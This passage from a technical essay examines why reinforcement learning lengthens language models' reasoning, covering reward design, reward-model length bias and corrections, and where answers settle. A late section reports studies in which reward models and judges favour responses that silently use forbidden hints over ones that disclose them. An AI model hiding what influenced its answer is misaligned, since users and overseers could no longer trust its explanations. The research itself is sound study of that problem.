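At that penalty per token, 50,000 tokens cancel the reward for one right answer. Some developers penalise length only in right answers, giving each a reward of 1 − γ|*o*|, where |*o*| is the response's length in tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this reward. The break-even γ then depends slightly on how long the response already was, and is about 0.000022 for a 5,000-token response.

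A discount factor, which shrinks the final reward by a fixed proportion for every token before it, would also penalize length. In the example, any factor below about 0.999975 per token would make the check lower the expected reward. But as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, developers commonly set the factor to 1, which means no discount. The only remaining penalty on length is then the cap on response length, because a response that reaches the cap usually earns nothing.

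In this example, the check changes the result of about one attempt in 100. In the other 99, it could be deleted without changing the answer. But the model doesn't know in advance which attempt contains the mistake, so it has to check all of them to gain the extra percentage point of accuracy. A habit that is useful on average can therefore add redundant text to most responses.

### How long solutions spread

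Rewarding only correct answers puts no penalty on extra tokens, but responses grow only if long ones also succeed more often than short ones. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues theoretically analyze a simple case in which a model learns one task from a mixture of short chains of thought and rare long ones. One such task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

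Suppose that 1% of responses are long ones that go through the bits one by one and are always right, while the other 99% guess and are right half the time. If the model repeatedly imitated only its right answers, the odds of a long response would double each round, and after seven rounds more than half of the responses would be long. The reward has no term for length, and all of the added length is useful work.

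Rewarding only correct answers shortens responses when the long ones fail more often. Peng and colleagues used a plain correctness reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already wrote at length. Across four mathematics benchmarks, its average response fell from 6,612 tokens to 6,061, while accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.1%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that median lengths fell for two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), an answer-only reward quickly shortened responses on one task, while adding a format reward kept them near their original length. Both versions reached similar accuracy.

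Even the batch settings can make responses shorten instead of lengthen during training. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small Qwen base model. When they made many small updates from each large batch of rollouts, responses got shorter and accuracy fell. When they made one update per batch, responses grew steadily and accuracy held up.

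### Credit for steps that did nothing

Padding could spread along with useful reasoning because every token of a correct rollout gets the same advantage. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with an R1-Zero-style reward. In each response, they located the first sentence by the end of which a program could extract the correct answer. As training went on, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that sentence. Correct responses also repeated their answer more often than incorrect responses to the same question. Wei and colleagues conclude that GRPO can reinforce this repetition together with the reasoning that found the answer.

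However, equal credit isn't enough to produce this growth, because updates to text that doesn't affect success cancel on average under an unbiased gradient. Suppose a model that has found the right answer rechecks it 60% of the time and stops 40% of the time, with an advantage of 0.5 either way. On average, the responses that recheck raise the log-odds of rechecking by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12, and those that stop lower them by the same amount.

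So padding grows only if the loss is biased, if padding correlates with success, or by chance. The bias from dividing the loss by response length would shorten responses here, because it favours stopping once an attempt is likely to succeed.

A correlation is more plausible, but Wei and colleagues' comparison doesn't quite establish one of the right kind, because right and wrong responses to a question differ in many ways before the answer appears. A better test would compare responses that are identical up to the first answer, where some then stop and others continue. My best guess is that checking helps on problems where the first answer is often wrong, and the model, which uses the same weights everywhere, also checks where it doesn't help. The reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so it doesn't correct this.

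In a small group of rollouts, a useless phrase may by chance appear in more right answers than wrong ones, so training reinforces it. Chance can also discourage a phrase, so it can't explain why responses grow steadily longer across many training runs. But it can make a habit permanent. Once nearly every response contains the phrase, there are too few responses without it for comparison, and the updates to it become tiny.

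Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) propose another incentive for longer reasoning in *Shorter but not Worse*. They point out that each further token, even an empty one, cannot raise the average uncertainty about the final answer, and infer that a model can gain certainty by writing more. The inequality is correct, but it compares earlier and later points in the same response. A model that states its answer immediately also has no uncertainty left, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how certain the model is.

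### Fatemi and colleagues' derivation

Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to failed attempts. They analyse PPO, which trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Write *V*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) for its prediction at token *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>* for the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one. The prediction error at each token, and the advantage that PPO computes from these errors, are

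$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The constant λ, often 0.95, makes distant errors count for less. Let the response have *T* tokens and a final reward *r*, and let *R* = *r* − *V*(*s*<sub>*T*−1</sub>) be the error at the last token. When the advantages of all the tokens are added up, *R* enters with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, which sum to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average loss:

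$$L_{\text{avg}}\ \propto\ -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

Here ε is the largest prediction error before the last token. For a wrong answer with *R* = −0.5, the first term is 10/*T*, which is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. A longer wrong answer therefore has a lower loss. For right answers the term is negative, so shorter ones have a lower loss.

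The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The 1/*T* comes from averaging over the response, so this part of the argument is a PPO version of the bias from dividing by length. The second term doesn't shrink as responses grow, so at 10,000 tokens the bound guarantees the result only if ε is below 0.00005. *R* must also have the same sign as the reward. If the value network learned to predict −0.5 on a problem the model never solves, *R* would be zero and the effect would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions lag behind the rewards because training also keeps the value network close to its previous state. A lower loss for long responses also doesn't by itself explain why the model would write them, since an update changes token probabilities and can't change the length of a response already sampled.

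A constant divisor might still leave some of the effect. With λ at 0.95, the final error has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier. The penalty for a failed response therefore falls mostly on about its last hundred tokens, including the one that ends it. A response that continues past that point gets almost no penalty there. Until the value network learns to predict these failures, training discourages ending a failed attempt more than prolonging it.

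Fatemi and colleagues tested their account by using PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, and responses grew longer. This is good evidence that length can grow without any successes to reinforce. They also show the loss falling as length rises, but that is weaker evidence, because averaging over tokens lowers the loss of long wrong answers whatever made them long. With GRPO, training on four unsolvable problems instead shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, which left only the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

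### A second phase that shortens responses

If failures lengthen responses and successes shorten them, further training on problems that the model sometimes solves should make it more concise. Fatemi and colleagues tried this with PPO on just eight problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and no reward for brevity. They used R1 distillations of two sizes:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
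|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by one to about three points on every mathematics benchmark. Fatemi and colleagues also chose the training checkpoints partly for their short responses. Roughly half of the text could be cut with only a small loss of accuracy on mathematics.

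### How problem difficulty changes the direction

When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the training data in their GSPO experiments, responses grew longer instead of collapsing in length. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning these problems require. If longer attempts succeed more often on such problems, a correctness reward will lengthen responses. The growth under LUSPO, which does not weight by length, supports this explanation, especially since the reward slightly penalized responses that approached the length cap.

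Common ways of choosing training problems also favour longer reasoning. A question that the model always gets right produces no update under GRPO, so developers often remove easy questions to save computation. Correct solutions to the harder questions that remain tend to be long. Bounhar and colleagues instead kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. The reward was 1 or 0, with no term for length. Average length across six benchmarks fell from 11,491 tokens to 6,270 after the first stage of training, and to 5,712 after a second stage on harder problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 73.3% to 60.0% after the first stage and rose to 70.0% after the second.

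The easy problems may not be the only reason the model's reasoning became shorter. Bounhar and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and more than 15% of responses hit the cap at the start of training. Those responses received no reward, which would have shortened the model's reasoning even without the easy problems. A matching run without the easy problems would show how much they contributed.

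Hard problems lengthen reasoning when the extra reasoning produces the successes, but they can shorten it if the rare successes are lucky guesses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem for which a model wrote only the boxed number 40, which happened to be right. Reinforcing that response teaches the model to skip the work. The same paper found that training on easy problems strengthened the model's internal features for direct answers and basic calculation and weakened those for deliberation.

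### Accuracy peaks before length does

Nohara and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with the length that training produces. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, keeping the data and settings the same within each comparison. To get a range of lengths, they trained the R1 distillation with two losses that have no length penalty, GRPO's and DAPO's, and with three methods that favour short answers at various strengths. For the other two models, they used DAPO's loss and one of the three methods. They tested all the trained models on four mathematics benchmarks, and the R1 distillation on code as well.

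In most of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalised version scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For the R1 distillation, the pattern held when Nohara and colleagues doubled the response limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncated answers don't explain it.

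They then counted how often the model's most common answer to a problem was right. This figure kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or had fallen. An invented example with two problems shows how both can hold:

| | Problem A: right answers | Problem B: right answers | Problem B: most common wrong answer | Accuracy of single responses | Most common answer right |
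|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 90% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 55% | 35% | 20% | 45% | 2 of 2 |

With longer reasoning, the same mistake no longer appears in most of the model's responses to problem B, so the right answer becomes the most common one. But the model also gets problem A wrong more often, and single responses become less accurate on average. Nohara and colleagues observed this wider spread of answers directly. Once responses became long, a growing share of them differed from the most common answer.

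The extra length therefore helps someone who samples many responses and takes a majority vote, but harms someone who reads only one. It is also hard to explain by the lack of a length penalty. A correctness reward scores single responses, so if the training problems behave like the test problems, the 6,600-token model would receive a higher average reward than the 12,000-token one. Growth beyond the peak would then mean that training failed to find the best policy, because of spillover or some remaining bias.

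The peak doesn't appear in every case. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, both Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest responses tested, with Qwen3-4B-Base rising from 13.3% to 21.5%. On the other benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty did at least as well as its best penalised versions. The compared models differ in training penalty as well as response length, so the curves don't show the effect of cutting a given model's responses short.

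### How much of the growth is useful work?

Removing the apparently redundant steps during training can show whether accuracy depends on them. Wei and colleagues look for rollouts that continue after reaching the right answer. They cut the reasoning at a point where the model, when prompted for a final answer, already gives the right one, and then have the model write a new final response. The edited rollout scores 1, a right but unedited one scores 0, and a wrong one scores −1. The loss also skips the reasoning that the original shares with its edited copy, so the original's lower score doesn't discourage the steps that led to the answer.

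In three Qwen3 reasoning models, this reduced thinking to between 72% and 78% of its original length, averaged over mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by less than half a point for the two smaller models and fell by one point for the largest. Most of the reduction came after the first right answer. The edits show that this text was unnecessary, but not that shared credit had caused it, because scoring a shorter right answer above a longer one in effect penalizes the extra tokens.

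*ATTNPO* (2026) describes other methods that train an auxiliary model to find the first right answer and penalise the redundant tokens after it. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) assign credit more finely by dividing each rollout wherever the model commits to an answer. They reward segments that lead to a right answer, penalise those that lead to a wrong one, and give less reward each time the model confirms a right answer again. Adding this method to Dr. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%, but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%.

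With Lee and colleagues' method, correct responses contained about twice as many contradictions that the model went on to resolve as with GRPO (0.92 per response against 0.47), and the reasoning was longer. Some apparent hesitation is the model correcting its own mistakes, so counting words like "wait" is a poor way to measure wasted reasoning.

When a model starts from short answers and its reasoning grows longer as its accuracy rises, the added text is probably mostly useful. In models that already reason at length, it seems that roughly a quarter of the text can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy, and about half with a loss of a few points on mathematics. These figures come from models with at most 30 billion parameters and mostly from competition problems, where a program can detect when the right answer has appeared. The removable share could be quite different on tasks where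 nobody can identify that point.

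## How does a reward model's preference for length produce padding?

When a program checks the answer, extra tokens don't lower the reward. A reward model can give longer responses higher scores, because it learns from people's choices between two responses, and people choose the longer one somewhat more often.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, with a record of which one someone chose. Developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single score *r*(*x*, *y*) for a response *y*, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula. This assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other:

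$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)), where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen response and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one.

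Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time when it has 100 more tokens. A reward model fits these choices by scoring the longer response ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher, or 0.002 per token. The comparisons don't record why people chose each response. A longer response may contain more useful detail, so a reward model that is bad at judging detail can still predict many choices from length.

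*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (answers to general questions), 59.6% in a Stack Exchange set (technical answers) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). The reward models' scores followed length much more closely than these figures suggest. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72.

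To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. In most of the pairs it ranked correctly by a wide margin, the preferred response was the longer one, and most of its confident mistakes came from scoring the longer response higher when the shorter one was preferred.

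### What optimization does with a small bonus

Suppose the reward is quality plus the bonus of 0.002 per token, and quality levels off as a response of *L* tokens gets longer, following 2(1 − *e*<sup>−*L*/100</sup>):

| Tokens | Quality | Length bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| 300 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 600 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

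As a response grows from 100 to 300 tokens, better quality accounts for most of the rise in reward. From 300 to 600 tokens, it accounts for about a seventh of the rise, and beyond 600 for almost none. Text that makes the response slightly worse also raises the reward, since a token that lowers quality by 0.001 still increases the reward by 0.001 overall.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this growth, but often not by much. With a penalty of strength β, the best achievable policy is

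$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model. If two responses are equally good and one is 300 tokens longer, the bonus multiplies the odds of the longer one by *e*<sup>0.6/β</sup>. That is 3.3 for β = 0.5 and about 400 for β = 0.1. A preference that barely shows in a single comparison can therefore decide what the trained model writes.

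GRPO can amplify the length bonus further, because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good responses of 300, 350, 400 and 450 tokens would differ in reward by at most 0.3, but their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Under a correctness reward, four correct responses would all receive the same reward and cause no update.

### How much of the improvement could length reproduce?

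Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against their reward models. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the rest came from answers moving to longer bands. Improvement within bands made up 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

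They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each method's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates, with average tokens in brackets:

| Dataset | PPO with reward model | PPO with length-only reward | Longest of 8 samples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
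| Stack Exchange | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. But on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest sample produced longer answers and much lower win rates than length-only training did. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, some of the added text was useful. The experiment is better evidence that these reward models taught little beyond length than that the extra length was padding. The simulated annotators may also favour long answers.

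### Separating length from quality

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) as the reward and fits it with the same Bradley-Terry loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO has the same problem. In one of the paper's datasets, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. A model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on such data wrote answers about twice as long. Answers were longer for smaller values of β, as the formula for the best policy predicts.

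Their correction adds the difference in length to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

When the longer answer won, the last term already explains part of the choice, so the model learns less from that pair than from one where the shorter answer won. With GPT-4 as judge, the corrected models' win rates at similar lengths were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A later variant, described in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), cut output length by 10–40%.

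*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates quality from length inside the reward model. The model outputs a score for each, and the sum of the two scores has to predict people's choices. An extra loss term pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of tokens towards zero and the length score's towards one. The developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone. This gave better results at a given length than subtracting a length penalty, although the penalty also helped. But if longer answers really are better on average, a quality score with no correlation to length will undervalue them.

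### Length bias in current reward models

Developers of newer reward models have curated their data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked whether the preference remained in five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each grade-school maths question, they took a wrong answer and a right answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and had a language model pad the right answer to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias would score the right answer above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

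All five models failed this test, but in different ways. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the ordinary pairs but ranked the right answer first much more often when it was padded. Several newer models overcorrected and were more likely to score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one.

Whether a reward model favours or penalises length also depends on the material. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, was one of the models that penalised padding in maths. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench2, however, its scores correlated positively with length (rank correlation 0.27).

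Pooling responses across prompts can hide the length bias that matters for training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute value of the pooled correlation between reward and length across the five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer models ended up with negative correlations, and three of these were larger in absolute value than before. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so these correlations would affect training.

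### Why subtracting a penalty can fail

The simplest remedy is to keep the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for each token. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the Skywork reward model. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, but on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, it fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty stayed at the starting model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause these changes.

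They call this reward bias substitution: correcting one flaw in a reward model shifts training towards another. A preference for confidence is a plausible second flaw here, because expressing doubt takes words and reward models score it lower. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The length penalty may also have removed hedges simply because they add length, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

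Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object to subtraction for a different reason. If every token costs the same, cutting 100 tokens earns as much for a useless answer as for an excellent one, so a model can raise its reward by writing short, bad answers. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward instead:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

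*R<sub>i</sub>* is the original reward of response *i*, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is its length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With the paper's setting of α = 0.33, a response keeps 75% of its reward at average length, 86% at half that length and 60% at twice that length. Shortening a response from twice the average to half the average therefore gains 0.23 if its original reward is 0.9, but only 0.03 if it is 0.1. A response with a reward of zero gains nothing by being short. Because the formula compares each response's length with that of others to the same prompt, long answers to difficult questions don't automatically receive a heavier penalty.

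Multiplication makes sense only if rewards can't be negative, since otherwise a longer response would move a negative score closer to zero. In the RLHF runs, Li and colleagues subtract a reference response's score from each response's score and pass the difference through a logistic function, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They set α to the largest value for which a response with the group's highest reward and average length almost always has a non-negative advantage in a short trial. Some longer correct responses may still get negative advantages, for example when 15 of 16 rollouts are correct.

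Li and colleagues tested the method with a reward model on chat and with checked answers on mathematics and code. Each cell gives the score, followed by average tokens:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2; 1,171 | 90.6; 2,343 | 92.8; 1,178 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard (chat) | 66.6; 1,139 | 85.8; 2,374 | 85.9; 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval (chat) | 40.1; 737 | 33.9; 1,993 | 44.1; 859 |
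| R1 distillation 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4; 13,213 | 57.1; 11,079 | 60.1; 7,923 |
| R1 distillation 7B, MATH-500 | 92.1; 3,994 | 92.1; 5,006 | 94.0; 1,764 |
| R1 distillation 7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7; 11,496 | 42.4; 10,956 | 41.6; 7,504 |

On Arena-Hard, GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, while GR³ reached a slightly higher score with almost no increase in length. About half of the GRPO model's text was therefore unnecessary for that score. The same Skywork reward model had penalised padded maths answers, so passing one test for length bias doesn't guarantee that chat answers will stay short. Averaging the loss probably didn't cause the doubling, because Li and colleagues' objective doesn't divide by response length.

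The two Qwen3-4B rows also show how much the measured benefit depends on the judge. Language models grade both chat benchmarks. After GRPO training, answers more than doubled in length on both, but the score rose by 19 points on Arena-Hard and fell by 6 on AlpacaEval. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists length among the most prominent biases of language-model judges.

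The case against subtracting a length penalty is weaker than the case for GR³. Li and colleagues report that subtraction degraded the task reward at every penalty strength they tried, because the model quickly learned to write short responses. But subtraction improved the balance between score and length in the *ODIN* experiments, so it doesn't always fail. The main GR³ results also cover only scores and lengths, so they wouldn't reveal a shift towards overconfidence like the one Lamparth and colleagues found.

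### Does the bias reach the reasoning?

All the RLHF results above concern visible answers. Singhal and colleagues trained models with no separate reasoning stage, as did Park and colleagues, and Li and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode for their chat experiments, so none of these experiments shows that a length-biased reward model lengthens the chain of thought.

A reward model that prefers length could encourage padding directly if it scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Developers of earlier chat models commonly scored the whole output, including any worked steps. Pan and colleagues warn that language-model judges and process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, may give longer chains higher scores whether or not the logic holds. *CoLD* (2025) proposes a length correction for process reward models in mathematics. However, scoring the reasoning could also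 shorten it, because long reasoning contains a lot of doubt and backtracking, and reward models tend to give expressions of doubt lower scores. Fein and colleagues tested single hedging sentences, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

A reward model that scores only the final answer, like DeepSeek-R1's for helpfulness, can still affect the reasoning, because training applies the same advantage to the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens. Suppose long reasoning tends to lead to answers that are 100 tokens longer, perhaps because the model has planned more points to cover. If the reward model adds 0.002 per answer token, rollouts with long reasoning score 0.20 higher on average, and training makes long reasoning more common. If answer length is unrelated to reasoning length, this effect averages out to zero.

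A habit of elaborating in answers might also spread to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. To separate the two routes, one could train a model twice against a reward model that reads only the answer, updating on all tokens in the first run and only on the answer's tokens in the second. If the reasoning still grew longer in the second run, the shared weights would have to be the cause.

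### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A reward model that scores the reasoning may also rate explanations that sound right above those that are true. Pan and colleagues call this faithfulness bias and attribute it to the fact that a reward model receives text but has no access to the computation behind it. Two identical explanations therefore get the same score even if one describes that computation accurately and the other is invented. This means the reward model can't detect unfaithful explanations, but experiments are needed to establish whether it scores them higher.

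In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. Among correct responses, the reward model gave lower scores to those that admitted using the book. Penalizing a broken instruction is reasonable, but here a response that breaks the instruction silently scores higher than one that admits it.

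Ferreira and colleagues then sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses stating that the model had used the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, a difference of only about three responses on a test set of 254. Most of the rise in accuracy came from the reward model selecting correct answers in general. When they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by 18.8 points without selection and 15.0 points with it, so selection didn't increase the benefit of having the solution.

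Their second task gives clearer evidence. The model had to choose a pronoun for a person with a stated profession and was instructed to avoid stereotypes. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the part attributable to the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Training the model with DPO on the reward models' rankings gave similar results. In seven of eight comparisons, the effect of the forbidden information grew while admissions grew more slowly or fell.

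Chua and Evans compared explanations more directly by collecting pairs of responses in which a reasoning model gave the same hinted answer to the same question, but only one response described the hint's influence. They had GPT-4o rate how well each response followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that didn't describe the influence won between 63% (for a Gemini model) and 71% (for a Qwen model) of the time. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in because they had no access to the reward models behind the systems they tested, and they didn't train a model on its ratings, although Pan and colleagues describe the result as a finding about models fine-tuned with reward models. The study therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that training on such ratings would make a model's reasoning less faithful.

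Length complicates this inference because describing a hint's influence makes a response longer. When Chua and Evans picked the shorter response in each pair, they chose the one that concealed the influence 69% to 82% of the time. GPT-4o's ratings may therefore partly reflect brevity or tidy reasoning. A reward model that favours long text could favour disclosure as a side effect, so removing its length bias might make the reasoning less likely to disclose what influenced the answer.

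## Does the answer depend on the extra reasoning?

Reasoning lengthened by training may include a lot of text that the answer doesn't need. Researchers have looked for such text in trained reasoning models by finding the point at which the answer stops changing. Often a third or more of the reasoning comes after that point. Developers can't safely delete all of it, because some of it is checking, which occasionally corrects a mistake.

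### When the answer stops changing

The most direct method is to repeat the early answering test after every sentence of reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Suppose a model answers C before any reasoning, then C, B, B, D, D and D after sentences one to six. The answer last changed after the fourth sentence, and the final two sentences did not change it.

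Forced answers also flicker. In mathematics, a typical response had between three and six switches that reversed within three sentences. Datta and colleagues therefore also calculated a smoothed version that ignores short-lived changes. For Qwen3-4B, it gives these figures:

| Task | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 43.1% |
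| Mathematics | 23.5% | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 56.6% |

Reasoning changed the answer on about three in four mathematics problems but hardly ever in tool choice. Averaged over all tasks, including these two, the answer changed on 32% of questions, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

The last column seems to leave out questions on which the answer never switched. All of the reasoning on those questions comes after the answer, so including them would bring the figure for tool choice close to 100%. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last switch.

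### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the same kind of cut but tracked the model's confidence. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer after *i* sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability most:

$$i^*=\underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

If the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.94 after each successive sentence, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises it the most, by 0.62. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer abruptly.

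Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after a certain boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

One experiment tested this by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from the 2025 AIME, either before or after the boundary where the supposedly idle text begins. When 20% of the numbers were changed by at most 5 each, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after it. The earlier text clearly mattered more. But when 50% of the numbers were changed, those figures fell to 27% and 72%, so corrupting the later text changed the answer in 28%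 of runs. Some of the altered numbers were probably restatements of the answer itself, but the result still shows that changing the later text could change the answer.

### How a probe reads an answer

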